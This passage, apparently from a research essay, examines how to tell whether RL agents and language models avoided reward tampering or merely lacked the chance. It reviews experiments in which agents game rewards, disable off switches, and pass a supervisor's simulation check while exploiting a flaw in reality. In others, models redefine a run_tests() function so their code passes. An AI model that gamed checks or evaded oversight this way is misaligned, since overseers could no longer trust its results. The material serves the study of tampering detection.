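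They mention this as a practical limitation of the platform, not as a controlled measurement of how tampering falls with distance. It still matters for interpreting a run without tampering, because moving a block across the room changes neither the learning rule nor what the agent would gain by tampering. The standard agent that tampered in 78% of episodes in Uesato and colleagues' experiments might have shown no tampering in a larger room, and an experimenter could have deliberately produced that result by moving the blocks farther from the agent.

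According to Kumar and colleagues, accidental tampering is also more likely when a single action can do more. If "go to the switch and press it" is one of four instructions that the agent can give to a lower-level controller, an agent that explores at random on 10% of its choices will select it that way once in 40 choices on average. When the same trip took eight separate moves, its probability was $1.5\times10^{-13}$. Tampering is also more likely when the task is closely tied to the feedback mechanism. A personal assistant that recommends political content will naturally recommend some polarizing content, so it explores ways of influencing its user while it learns the intended job. In REALab, by contrast, the agent can gather apples without touching a block. Kumar and colleagues conclude that tampering is less likely there than in many real applications, which makes finding no tampering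 in REALab weaker evidence than finding it.

An agent with plenty of experience with the blocks can also avoid tampering if they are far away. Uesato and colleagues trained agents to maximize approval of each action separately, without planning ahead. These agents tampered only when their apple-gathering route brought them to a block, which happened in 26% of episodes for one version and 18% for the other. If the blocks were far from the route, no single step toward them would earn more approval. After training, such an agent's log could show no tampering, just like that of an agent that had never found the blocks, and only its earlier training record would distinguish the two.

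Safeguards can also delay an agent's discovery of how to tamper. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, then penalized a standard agent and ended the episode whenever the network assigned tampering a probability above 50%. The agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, which often escaped detection. It took longer to learn this than the agent without a detector took to start tampering, but by the end it tampered in 84% of episodes. A researcher who had stopped the run early enough could have wrongly concluded that the detector prevented tampering.

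### Timing in language models

The time of discovery can also depend on training settings unrelated to the loophole. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs in which language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. In most runs, the prompt mentioned but did not show the function that would test the solution. A model could pass by writing its own version of the function, which is tampering because it replaces part of the process that produces the reward.

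Deng and colleagues recorded the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole. For the same starting model, that step came early or late depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem. It also varied between runs with identical settings. A model that exploited the loophole more often before training didn't necessarily reach that step sooner.

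Sampling more answers per problem could bring the halfway point forward. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a rare exploit being more likely to turn up and be reinforced. If an exploit appears in 1% of answers, a set of 16 independent answers contains it 15% of the time, and a set of 64 contains it 47% of the time. The order of the problems also had a large effect. Runs using four orders that the researchers designed and selected with a simulator reached the halfway point 96.6% later, on average, than runs using four ordinary orders. With the same loophole and problems, a run that ended between those two points would look mostly honest with one kind of order and mostly corrupt with the other.

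A model that rarely uses an exploit may still be able to find it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI's researchers suspect that the tendency to exploit did not readily carry over from one problem to the next.

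A separate experiment gives some evidence that weak generalization slowed the reinforcement learning. Models trained directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit were tested on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without the request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Qwen could evidently find many of the exploits, so inability doesn't fully explain its low rate without the request. Weak generalization is therefore a plausible explanation for the slow reinforcement learning, though the experiment used different training and mostly different model sizes. An instruction to look for exploits also changes what a model tries during training, so the faster learning it produced is compatible with either limited exploration or weak generalization.

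### When early competence hides the better policy

Exploration can also fail because an agent is good at finding reward from the start. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted Leike and colleagues' gridworlds to text and trained models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of them. The four did not include the tomato world, so the training results concern reward gaming and navigation rather than tampering. Still, they show models settling on one way to earn reward before trying others.

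The training algorithm sampled four attempts from the same starting position and strengthened the behavior in those that scored above the group's average. If all four attempts take the same route and score the same, none is above average, so the algorithm strengthens nothing.

In one world, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score always applies the penalty. The 1.5B and 3B models soon settled on the shortcut, and their hidden score stayed near zero while the observed reward rose. The 14B model reached about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden score, in runs that ended before training had fully converged. In the boat race, the 7B and 14B models learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile, which earned an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

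Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to the models' initial competence. The models could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so training reinforced that behavior before they had sampled the safe policy. The researchers then tried several remedies:

- They compared actions taken from the same state, so that individual steps received credit. The models converged on the same behavior.
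- They wrote prompts that encouraged the model to visit unexplored areas and question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, but settled on the shortcut once it had found it.
- They showed the model its last ten steps instead of its last two, which made no difference.
- They added an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choice of the next token less predictable. A coefficient of 0.01 did not change the exploitative behavior, and 0.1 made the outputs incoherent.

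Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the bonus failed because it varies individual tokens, whereas finding the safe policy requires the model to keep to a different route for many steps. The eight-move calculation illustrates the same difficulty, since independent deviations rarely combine into a long detour.

Poor exploration is probably only part of the explanation in these two worlds. In the boat race, laps and shuttling earn about the same observed reward (an untrained larger model that completed laps collected about 24), so a model that discovered laps would have had little reason to switch. In the other world, the shortcut earns more than the detour when the supervisor is absent. More exploration would not correct a reward signal that favors the wrong behavior or doesn't distinguish it from the right one.

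A third world is a clearer case of models missing a behavior that their own reward favors, because there the observed reward and the hidden score are the same. The agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water, and each step lowers its reward by 1. Models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and stopped the penalties. Drowning quickly scored better than wandering around without finding the goal. Reaching the goal scored far better than either, and one run of the 14B model earned about 45 this way, but other runs of the same model did not reliably learn to do it.

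Poor exploration can therefore keep an agent from discovering good behavior as easily as bad. It kept the agent on the island from finding the goal, just as it keeps the agent in the diamond world from finding the switch. If the switch were three moves from the start and the diamond were at the end of the winding passage, the agent might settle on tampering and never learn to deliver a diamond.

### What the training logs can show

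To find out whether limited exploration explains a clean run, a researcher needs the agent's history throughout training. Three records are especially useful: how often the agent reached a state from which it could tamper, how often it tried the tampering action there, and what value it had learned to expect from that action. For a Q-learning agent in the 14-step diamond world, with the whole trip to the switch again counted as one action, the main patterns would be these:

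| Visits to the passage | Presses of the switch | Estimated value of the trip | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Still the starting value | The agent never found the passage |
| Many | None | Still the starting value | The agent never completed the trip |
| A few | One to three | Above 0 but below 2 | The agent found the switch, but too rarely to prefer it |
| Many | Many | Settled below 2 | Pressing the switch did not pay, or the algorithm did not credit it |

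Limited exploration explains the first three patterns but not the fourth, which one of Uesato and colleagues' agents probably fits. That agent learned from approval of an action drawn separately from the one it took, so corrupting the feedback did not systematically favor the action that corrupted it. After training, it still crossed the tampering threshold in about 300 of 5,000 test episodes (6%), the same rate as an agent trained on true rewards. Since it touched the blocks that often in its ordinary behavior, a lack of contact is unlikely to explain why it didn't tamper more.

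Value estimates from a neural network need more careful interpretation, because an update for one state changes parameters that the network also uses for other states. The estimate for pressing the switch can therefore change even if the agent has never pressed it. Without the visit and attempt counts, a researcher can't tell whether a low estimate came from pressing the switch or from updates for other states. Some algorithms, including the one Çağatan and Zhao used, don't learn value estimates. For these, a researcher can save copies of the policy during training and check the probability each copy gives to tampering in the relevant state.

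Researchers should count tampering attempts even when they earn no reward. In REALab, this means logging every small displacement of a block as well as the large ones that cross a threshold. Deng and colleagues classified the answers sampled at every training step, and they labeled an attempt to replace the test function a "hack" even if it failed to earn the reward. Such a record can show whether a model never tried an exploit or tried and failed. But a language model with no recorded attempts may still have recognized the exploit and deliberately avoided it.

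## If the agent could have tampered and did not, how much does that show?

Suppose the wall in the diamond world is down, and the agent walks past the exposed switch to deliver its diamonds. This may be evidence that the agent cares about diamonds, but only to the extent that a signal-directed agent would have acted differently. A signal-directed agent presses the switch if it notices the switch, understands that pressing it raises the signal, can reach and press it, and gains more that way than by delivering. If any of these conditions fails, it delivers diamonds too, and the run doesn't distinguish it from an outcome-directed agent.

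### Noticing, understanding and carrying out

An agent can miss an opportunity to tamper even when it is right beside it. In the version of rocks and diamonds with fake diamonds, the agent sees only four cells, all above it and to its right. A tampering tile below it or to its left is out of view, so the agent can walk past the tile without seeing it.

An agent can also see the relevant object and misread it. Çağatan and Zhao tested four large language models in the text gridworlds without training them there. In one world, a supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first reaches a button that disables the off switch. Disabling the switch interferes with the supervisor rather than with the signal, so it falls outside the definition of tampering, but we can still ask how much it shows when an agent leaves the button alone.

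Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the hidden safety measure in this world, about the highest possible score, while both GPT models scored below zero. Çağatan and Zhao found in its episodes that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile, and when the supervisor shut it down, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up." Interruptions often kept it from the goal, so its observed reward averaged −1.64. Whatever its goal is, a model has no reason to disable the off switch if it doesn't know that the tile can stop it.

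The tomato world is a less clear-cut case. Three of the models collected two to four times as much observed reward as hidden reward (GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 observed and 3.41 hidden). Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both, and its two averages agreed for each of the five random seeds. A model that cared about watering would show the same agreement, but it should also water well. The maximum is about 15 for hidden reward and about 55 for observed reward, so this model was far from mastering either the task or the tampering.

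The prompts also left out the goal and the reward. Çağatan and Zhao wanted the models to treat the worlds as new instead of repeating safe behavior they might have learned from published descriptions, so each prompt gave only the grid, the agent's symbol, the available moves and the recent history. A model that isn't told it has a score can't choose the bucket in order to raise that score. Withholding the goal can also lower performance. When the researchers told the same model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

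An agent may understand an opportunity to tamper but fail to use it. In another gridworld, GPT-5-mini had to get around a row of lava to reach a goal. In one episode it correctly planned to move up through the gap beyond the lava, but it miscounted the columns, decided it was already under the gap, and stepped into the lava. Its average score in that world was −34.12, against a maximum of about 40. A model that misjudges its position this badly could try to reach a switch and fail.

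Some tampering also requires the agent to know when to stop. In the fake-diamond world, each visit to the special tile adds one fake diamond to the agent's view, but trying to add a fifth removes them all. An agent that kept returning to the tile could finish an episode with an accurate view of the world and no extra reward. If the log recorded only the sensor's final state, that episode would appear free of tampering.

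### Whether tampering pays for the agent in question

REALab allows a comparison of three agents with different things to gain from tampering. They worked in the same kind of room, with the same apples and movable blocks, but the blocks encoded different feedback for each agent.

- The reward agent read its ordinary reward from the blocks, that is, the change in its score. It went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.
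- The value-advice agent read a rating of the action it was considering, from a neural network that already knew how to score well. It learned to choose the action with the highest rating at each step. It gathered apples until an apple brought it right next to a block, and then it picked up the block and carried it, because that raised the rating it read.
- The imitation agent read the action that a skilled demonstrator would have taken, and it learned to copy that action. It gathered apples, somewhat less well than the demonstrator, and never tampered.

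The value-advice agent's behavior would look exactly like that of an agent that cared about apples when it was on the far side of the room, where no single action could move a block.

The imitation agent is harder to interpret. In theory it could benefit from jamming a register at a constant value, because a demonstrator that always appears to do the same thing is easy to copy. Kumar and colleagues are unsure whether this kind of training would push an agent toward such a plan, and they never saw it happen. But the training also did not favor apples as such. The agent learned to match a demonstrator, and it would presumably have learned to throw the blocks around if the demonstrator had done that.

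Whether an agent tampers can depend on its learning rule, even when the feedback is the same. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained four algorithms in the off-switch world. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their total reward, learned to disable it.

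The reason lies in how each algorithm values a step. Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action available afterward:

$$R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. On the interruption tile, the best action is to walk on toward the goal. The formula counts the value of that action even if the supervisor then holds the agent in place. The interruption therefore never lowers the estimated value of the route, and a detour to the button only wastes steps. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually took place, so the cost of being held in place enters its estimates.

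This feature of Q-learning does harm in another world, where a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gives a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the two algorithms that had disabled the off switch avoided it. A researcher who saw only the off-switch world might conclude that the Q-learning agent respects its supervisor. The whisky result suggests that the agent left the switch alone because its learning rule ignores anything that overrides its actions.

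Tampering can also fail to increase reward because someone is checking for it. In another experiment by Langlois and Everitt, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. It can exploit a flaw in the reward to get 1 instead of 0 in the simulation and 3 instead of 2 in reality. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent gets −3.

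In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy arrived at a policy that does the task honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Exploiting the flaw is reward gaming rather than tampering, but the same logic would apply to a switch. The agent passes the supervisor's check, but this is no evidence of honesty, because an agent that wants the highest reward has every reason to pass it.

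### A free reset and a priced one

An agent may also tamper in a way that its own reward doesn't justify. In the preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, the agents earned reward for relieving three artificial needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number $h_k$ between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows over time. Their combined strength is $D=\sum_k h_k^2$, which starts at 0.75, and the reward for relieving needs at each step is the drop in $D$.

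When these rewards are added up over an episode, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le 0.75.$$

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that resets all three needs to zero. This is tampering with the input to the reward, since it relieves the needs without any exploring, picking up or opening. But an episode in which the agent never reaches the goal cannot return more than 0.75, however often it presses reset. In each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, a route that used one or two resets and also reached the goal returned at least 1.462. Solving the task was therefore always the better plan, even for an agent that cared only about its total reward.

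The trained agents did not behave that way. They learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the free reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it on the same random seeds. In a second world, they learned to solve it in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

These agents' policies remained close to random, so their behavior does not show that they had learned to pursue the reset. In two of the four settings, they pressed reset on about 6% and 10% of steps, less often than the 14% that random choice among seven actions would produce. In the other two, where the needs grew faster, they pressed it on 27% and 19% of steps. Metoyer himself says that the algorithm failed to learn the task. One explanation, which he did not test, is that an almost random policy already keeps the needs low, so the rare reward for reaching the goal has little influence on training.

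Metoyer then charged a price for each press, in one of the settings:

| Price per press | Training runs that solved the task | Agents averaging at least one press per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

When each reset press carried a penalty of 1, all 20 agents did the task and almost never used the reset. The algorithm, the world and the reset action were the same as in the failed runs, so the penalty explains the good record. Pressing the reset at the start of an episode relieves needs worth 0.75 but incurs the penalty of 1, so even a signal-directed agent has a reason to avoid it.

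The results at lower reset penalties show why it isn't enough to work out what an ideal agent would gain. With no penalty for resetting, an ideal agent would have pressed once or twice and gone on to the goal. To interpret a clean run, we need to know whether this agent, with this training, would have learned to tamper if it were signal-directed. An analysis of the best possible policy can lead us to expect tampering that such an agent would not have learned, or to miss tampering that it would have.

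### Weighing a clean run with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule puts a number on how much a clean run should change someone's mind. Let $O$ be the hypothesis that the agent is outcome-directed and $S$ the hypothesis that it is signal-directed. Then

$$P(O\mid\text{clean})=\frac{P(O)\,P(\text{clean}\mid O)}{P(O)\,P(\text{clean}\mid O)+P(S)\,P(\text{clean}\mid S)}.$$

Suppose the agent is equally likely to be outcome-directed or signal-directed, and an outcome-directed agent never tampers. If $t$ is the chance that a signal-directed agent would have tampered in this run, then the probability that an agent that did not tamper is outcome-directed is $1/(2-t)$.

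The value of $t$ depends on all four conditions. A random agent had a chance of about 0.14 of finding the switch at the end of the winding passage in 10,000 episodes. Suppose a signal-directed agent that knows about the switch has a 0.9 chance of meeting all three other conditions, which are understanding the switch, being able to use it and standing to gain from it. Then $t=0.14\times0.9=0.126$, and a clean run raises the probability of $O$ from 50% to about 53%. If the switch is conspicuous enough that the agent has a 0.95 chance of finding it, $t$ is 0.855 and the probability rises to about 87%.

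Moderate doubts about each condition add up. If each of the four holds with probability 0.9, given the ones before it, then $t=0.9^4\approx0.656$ and the clean run brings the probability to 74%.

These figures leave out the agent with a routine, which also walks past the switch. If the routine is a third hypothesis with the same starting probability as the others, the formula becomes $1/(3-t)$:

| Chance that a signal-directed agent would have tampered | Probability of outcome-directed, without the routine | Probability of outcome-directed, with the routine |
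|---|---|---|
| 0.126 | 53% | 35% |
| 0.656 | 74% | 43% |
| 0.855 | 87% | 47% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

The last row shows the strongest evidence a clean run can give. It rules out the signal-directed agent but leaves the probability of the outcome-directed agent at 50%, because the routine would produce the same run. No number of further clean runs would distinguish those two.

The equal starting probabilities are also an assumption, and the argument about coinciding rewards does not establish them. Someone who initially thought a signal-directed agent nine times as likely as an outcome-directed one, and who left out the routine, would put the probability that the agent is outcome-directed at 43% after a clean run with $t=0.855$.

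An outcome-directed agent may also tamper by accident, so a clean run is slightly weaker evidence that an agent is outcome-directed. In REALab, the agent trained on true rewards crossed the tampering threshold in 6% of episodes. If an outcome-directed agent has a 0.94 chance of a clean run and $t$ is 0.126, a clean run raises the probability that the agent is outcome-directed only from 50% to 52%.

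The hardest number to estimate is $t$, because it describes an agent that the researcher may not have. A comparison agent can help. The standard REALab agent tampered in 78% of episodes, so we at least know that the blocks were within reach and that tampering brought reward. If 0.78 were the right value of $t$ for another agent in the same room, one clean episode would bring the probability of $O$ to 82%, again leaving out the routine. But the standard agent had learned to move blocks because it was rewarded for doing so during training. A signal-directed agent without that experience could be much less likely to tamper.

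Even informed predictions of how agents will behave can be far off. Metoyer had already run several rounds of experiments with the same reward when he predicted the results of one with a penalty of 0.1. He expected 17 of 20 agents to press reset at least once per episode and 3 to solve the task. Instead, 7 pressed it that often and all 20 solved the task.

Repeated runs strengthen the evidence only if each gives the agent a fresh chance to tamper. With $t=0.126$, a signal-directed agent would produce ten independent clean runs with probability $0.874^{10}\approx0.26$, and observing them would raise the probability of $O$ to 79%. But suppose $t$ is low mainly because the agent probably never learned about the switch. An agent with a frozen policy no longer learns, so if it did not know about the switch in the first episode, it will not know about it in the tenth. Ten clean episodes are then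 little more evidence than one, and the probability of $O$ stays near 53%.

### What a count of zero rules out

Statistics can put an upper limit on how often tampering occurs, even if it never occurred in the sample. If an agent tampers in a fraction $p$ of episodes, independently each time, the chance of seeing no tampering in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

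$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 300 episodes without tampering, the 95% upper bound on the tampering rate is about 1%. An agent that tampered in more than 1% of episodes would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without tampering. The bound doesn't mean that the agent tampers in 1% of episodes, or that there is a 95% probability that its tampering rate is below 1%.

The bound also applies only to the tested policy in the tested world. If the switch was behind a wall in all 300 episodes, the bound covers only behavior when the switch is behind a wall. If the policy and the world contain no randomness and every episode starts from the same layout, all 300 episodes are identical and provide no more evidence than one.

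To predict what the next trained agent will do, the researcher has to count training runs instead of episodes. If 10 agents trained separately all stay clean, the bound on the share of training runs that produce a tampering agent is about 26%. Testing each agent for 300 episodes gives 3,000 clean episodes, but still only 10 training runs. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 clean runs, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

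Published intervals can look wider than these figures because they bound the rate from both sides. Metoyer's two-sided 95% intervals are 0 to 31% for none in 10 and 0 to 17% for none in 20.

A small number of training runs can miss a behavior that a substantial minority of agents would learn. In one of Metoyer's settings without a reset, 4 of 20 agents learned to keep collecting a repeatable reward, such as the one for picking up the key, instead of finishing the task. If the true share is 20%, a researcher who trained only 10 agents would have about an 11% chance of never seeing this behavior.

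### When the objective is written into the design

For some agents, a researcher can read the objective in the code instead of inferring it from behavior. A planner, for example, is a program that predicts the results of possible action sequences and picks the sequence that scores best by a rule written in its code.

Everitt and colleagues use this to design an agent with no reason to change its reward function. A standard agent planning at time $k$ maximizes

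$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at time $t$ and $m$ is the end of the episode. It can raise this sum by changing the later reward functions. A *current-reward-function agent* instead maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

so it judges every future state by the reward function it has now. A future in which a new function gives high rewards for rocks is worth no more to it unless its present function also values rocks.

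This design has two variants. In the rocks-and-diamonds world with changeable multipliers, the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks, and a visit to the user corrects it. One variant anticipates that its later actions will follow whatever function it has by then, so it has a reason to keep the present one. It stays off the multiplier tiles, but it also avoids the user and collects rocks. The other variant plans as if it would follow the present function for the rest of the episode, so it has no reason to cause or prevent a correction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that it gathers diamonds as intended. If a log recorded only visits to the multiplier tiles, neither variant would appear to tamper.

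Their proof for the second variant assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world rather than the reward function itself. The first assumption would fail if other agents could read the function, because the agent might then want to change the function to convince them that it would cooperate. If both assumptions hold, the agent has no incentive to tamper with the function, and a researcher can know this before the first run. The researcher can then use runs without tampering to check whether the program implements the design and whether the assumptions hold.

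The stated rule also has to measure the right quantity. The switch in the diamond world jams the sensor and leaves the rule untouched. A planner whose rule adds up predicted sensor readings would press the switch for a predicted total of 6, even if it always judged the future by its present rule. A planner whose rule adds up predicted deliveries would value the same plan at 0 and deliver two diamonds instead. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a separate problem. One of their solutions is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

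This is an exception to the difficulty of inferring goals from runs without tampering, but it covers few of the agents in toy testbeds. Most of them are trained networks, and nobody wrote an objective into them. Everitt and colleagues say they analyze only whether the training objective gives the right incentives, not whether a trained model that itself plans toward a goal has adopted that objective. They leave it to future work to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible.

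### Passing a valid but incomplete test

Kumar and colleagues propose REALab as a unit test, a small check that a component should pass before anyone relies on it in a larger system. They call it a "valid but incomplete" test. They advise great caution about using a design anywhere else if it tampers in REALab, but a design that passes may still tamper in the real world.

They base this on what they admit is a subjective judgment that avoiding tampering is no harder in REALab than outside it. The room offers many ways to move a block, but far fewer ways to tamper than an agent would have if it managed an economy or advised a person. A detector that recognizes every kind of tampering in the room could therefore miss most of the kinds possible elsewhere. Evidence from physical barriers has the same weakness, because a designer can place the blocks out of reach but would find it much harder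 to isolate a system from a human supervisor it has to talk to.

REALab also leaves out some kinds of tampering. Moving a two-block register can change one reading or shift all later readings by a constant, but it can't raise the feedback for one kind of action without changing the rest. The agent also can't alter its own source code or internal activations. An agent design with a strong incentive to tamper in one of these ways would pass the test because REALab gives it no way to do so.

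Failing such a test can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all designs are prone to tampering in real use, and that REALab exposes 40% of the prone designs and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. A design that fails then has a 95% probability of being prone, while passing only lowers the probability from 50% to 38%. If the test exposed 90% of the prone designs, passing would lower it to about 9%.

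## How is a tampering opportunity held back for a test, and what have such tests found?

An agent may go through training without tampering simply because it has no way to tamper. Researchers can check for this with a held-out test, which gives the agent its first opportunity to tamper after training, when its policy no longer changes. Training therefore cannot have rewarded the agent for using that opportunity.

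### The procedure

For an agent trained behind a wall, as in the diamond world, the test has four steps:

1. Train the agent with the wall up, and confirm from the log that the signal and the outcome agreed on every step.
2. Freeze the policy by switching off all updates to its parameters, along with anything else that adapts to new data, such as running averages that rescale the agent's inputs.
3. Open the wall and change nothing else.
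4. Record the agent's first choices, before a tampered signal can teach it anything.

The fourth step is needed because some agents can learn without any change to their parameters. A recurrent network carries an internal state between steps, and a language model can reread the earlier part of its context. If such an agent pressed a switch by accident and saw the sensor reading jump, it could press again because of the jump, and that second press might not reflect the policy that came out of training. An agent with no memory can't learn this way, so the researcher can use its later test episodes too.

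Freezing the policy also determines which agent is tested. Let $T(W)$ be the policy that a training procedure produces in world $W$. Let $W_0$ be a world where tampering is impossible, and $W_1$ the same world with tampering possible. A held-out test runs $T(W_0)$ in $W_1$. Many experiments instead train a new agent in $W_1$ from the start, and so run $T(W_1)$ in $W_1$. If that agent tampers, training found the exploit and reinforced it. We learn what the reward and the algorithm lead to in $W_1$, but nothing about $T(W_0)$, which was not part of the experiment.

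A researcher could also open the wall and let the old agent keep learning. Its first choices would come from $T(W_0)$, while later ones would increasingly reflect the rewards it received after the wall opened.

### A lever and a coin

Psychologists had a similar problem with rats that had learned to press a lever for food. Such a rat may press because it wants the food or out of habit, and its behavior looks the same either way as long as it still likes the food. Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave rats one kind of food pellet for pressing a lever and another kind for free. They then taught each rat to avoid one of the two foods by pairing it with an injection that causes nausea, and returned the rats to the lever. Rats that had learned to avoid the lever's food pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free food. Psychologists call this an outcome-devaluation test.

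No food arrived during the final test. If it had, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant, and a drop in pressing would not have shown what the rat was pressing for beforehand. Withholding the food serves the same purpose as freezing a policy. The free food was also a useful control, since nausea or a general loss of appetite should have affected both groups.

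Pressing the lever had never brought the rats a food they disliked, so to press less, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had learned about the food elsewhere. An agent in a tampering test similarly has to combine a fact about the switch with whatever it is pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind on reinforcement learning agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It still avoided the obstacles on the way, so a loss of skill doesn't explain why it left the coin behind.

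The CoinRun experiment shows that testing a frozen policy can reveal a difference that training rewards could not, although it involved no tampering and both candidate goals were ordinary places in the level. It also had an advantage over a tampering test, because its agent had collected coins throughout training, while an agent behind a wall has never used the switch.

### What a good test has to control for

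An agent might press a newly exposed switch because the opening in the wall confuses it, or because it tends to approach unfamiliar objects. To check for this, the researcher can add a decoy switch that looks similar and is just as far away but does nothing. An agent that is merely drawn to switches should press the decoy about as often as the working one.

Frozen policies make this comparison easier than it is with animals. The researcher can copy the agent and test one copy with the working switch and another with the decoy, and neither copy is affected by the other's experience. Suppose 30 agents take both tests and 20 of them behave the same way in each. Of the other ten, nine press only the working switch and one presses only the decoy. If the two switches were equally attractive, each of those ten agents would be as likely to press one as the other. A split at least this favorable to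 the working switch would then have probability

$$\frac{10+1}{2^{10}}\approx 0.011.$$

A third switch could lower the signal, for example by jamming the sensor at 0. Some agents may have learned to approach anything that changes the sensor reading, up or down, and they would press this switch too. An agent whose goal is a higher signal would avoid it if it could predict the effect. All three switches should be the same number of steps away, because otherwise the agent may choose among them by distance.

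The agent must also be able to reach and operate the switch. The researcher can ensure this by putting a harmless switch in the training world, such as one that opens a door on the delivery route, so that the agent practices walking up to a switch and pressing it. This also rewards the agent for pressing switches in general, which is another reason to include the decoy. Alternatively, the researcher can copy the agent after the test, reward the copy for reaching the switch and see how quickly it learns. This extra training can't affect the result because the original agent has already made its choice.

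It is harder to let the agent know what the switch does without rewarding it for pressing. A planner with a learned model of the world could watch the switch move the sensor during episodes that carry no reward. The researcher could then check whether the model correctly predicts the reading after a press, and run the test only if it does. A simple Q-learning agent has nowhere to store this fact, because watching the switch without reward leaves its value estimates unchanged. A test that opened the wall to such an agent would mostly measure its starting estimates.

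A researcher can describe the switch in a language model's prompt, but the model may take the description as a suggestion to use the switch. Asking for the exploit outright is still a useful separate test of ability. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, such a request showed that Qwen's low rate of unprompted exploits was not simply due to a lack of skill.

Tampering should also earn the agent much more reward than doing the task. In his earlier paper on resettable needs, Metoyer calculated the best possible policy for a simplified version of the task on a small grid. At the two rates of need growth he used with the reset, tampering improved the best return by only 0.012 and 0.048. An agent that cared only about its reward could miss such a small gain because of a slight error in its estimates. A switch that gave three times as much reward as the task would make a better test.

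Finally, the researcher needs many agents from separate training runs. Even if 20 such agents all leave the switch alone, up to about 14% of training runs could still produce a tampering agent (95% upper confidence bound).

### A coding loophole open to three models

A coding experiment comes close to this design. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to solve LeetCode programming problems. A function called `run_tests()` checked each answer, and the model received a reward if its code passed. In the version with a loophole, the prompt named this function, and the model could replace it by defining its own `run_tests()`. The prompt never told the model that it could do this.

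A second set of models was trained on the same problems with the loophole closed. The researchers then tested the trained models and the original model on problems with the loophole open. They counted an answer as exploiting the loophole if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

| Model | Loophole during training | Answers that exploited it in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No training | About 0% |
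| Trained without the loophole | Closed | About 0% |
| Trained with the loophole | Open | About 79% |

The models trained with the loophole replaced the test function in another 14% of answers even though those answers were correct. In total, they tried to override the evaluation about 93% of the time.

The researchers renamed the function for the evaluation, picking from a list of alternatives such as `verify_answer`. A model that had only memorized a `run_tests()` definition would have failed to replace a function with another name. The 79% therefore doesn't come from repeating one fixed string, though it could still come from a habit of defining whatever function the prompt mentions.

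The middle row of the table shows the held-out test, in which the models first had access to the loophole after training. They almost never used it. However, their training prompts hadn't mentioned an evaluation function, and only one short sentence in the evaluation named it, so they may not have realized that they could replace it. Before any training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of answers, so training without the loophole had almost no tampering to remove.

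The models in the last row show that Qwen3-4B can carry out the exploit, but only after 80 to 100 training steps in which some attempts earned a reward. They can't show whether a model without that experience understands the opportunity. In another part of the study, the researchers looked for prompts that made the original model exploit the loophole more often. Giving such a prompt to the models trained without the loophole would help show whether they could exploit it but normally didn't.

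The small number of training runs also limits what these tests can show. *Steering RL Training* used three runs for each condition and ten answers per problem. Even if none of three runs produces a model that exploits the loophole, the true share of runs that would produce one could be as high as 63%, at the 95% upper bound.

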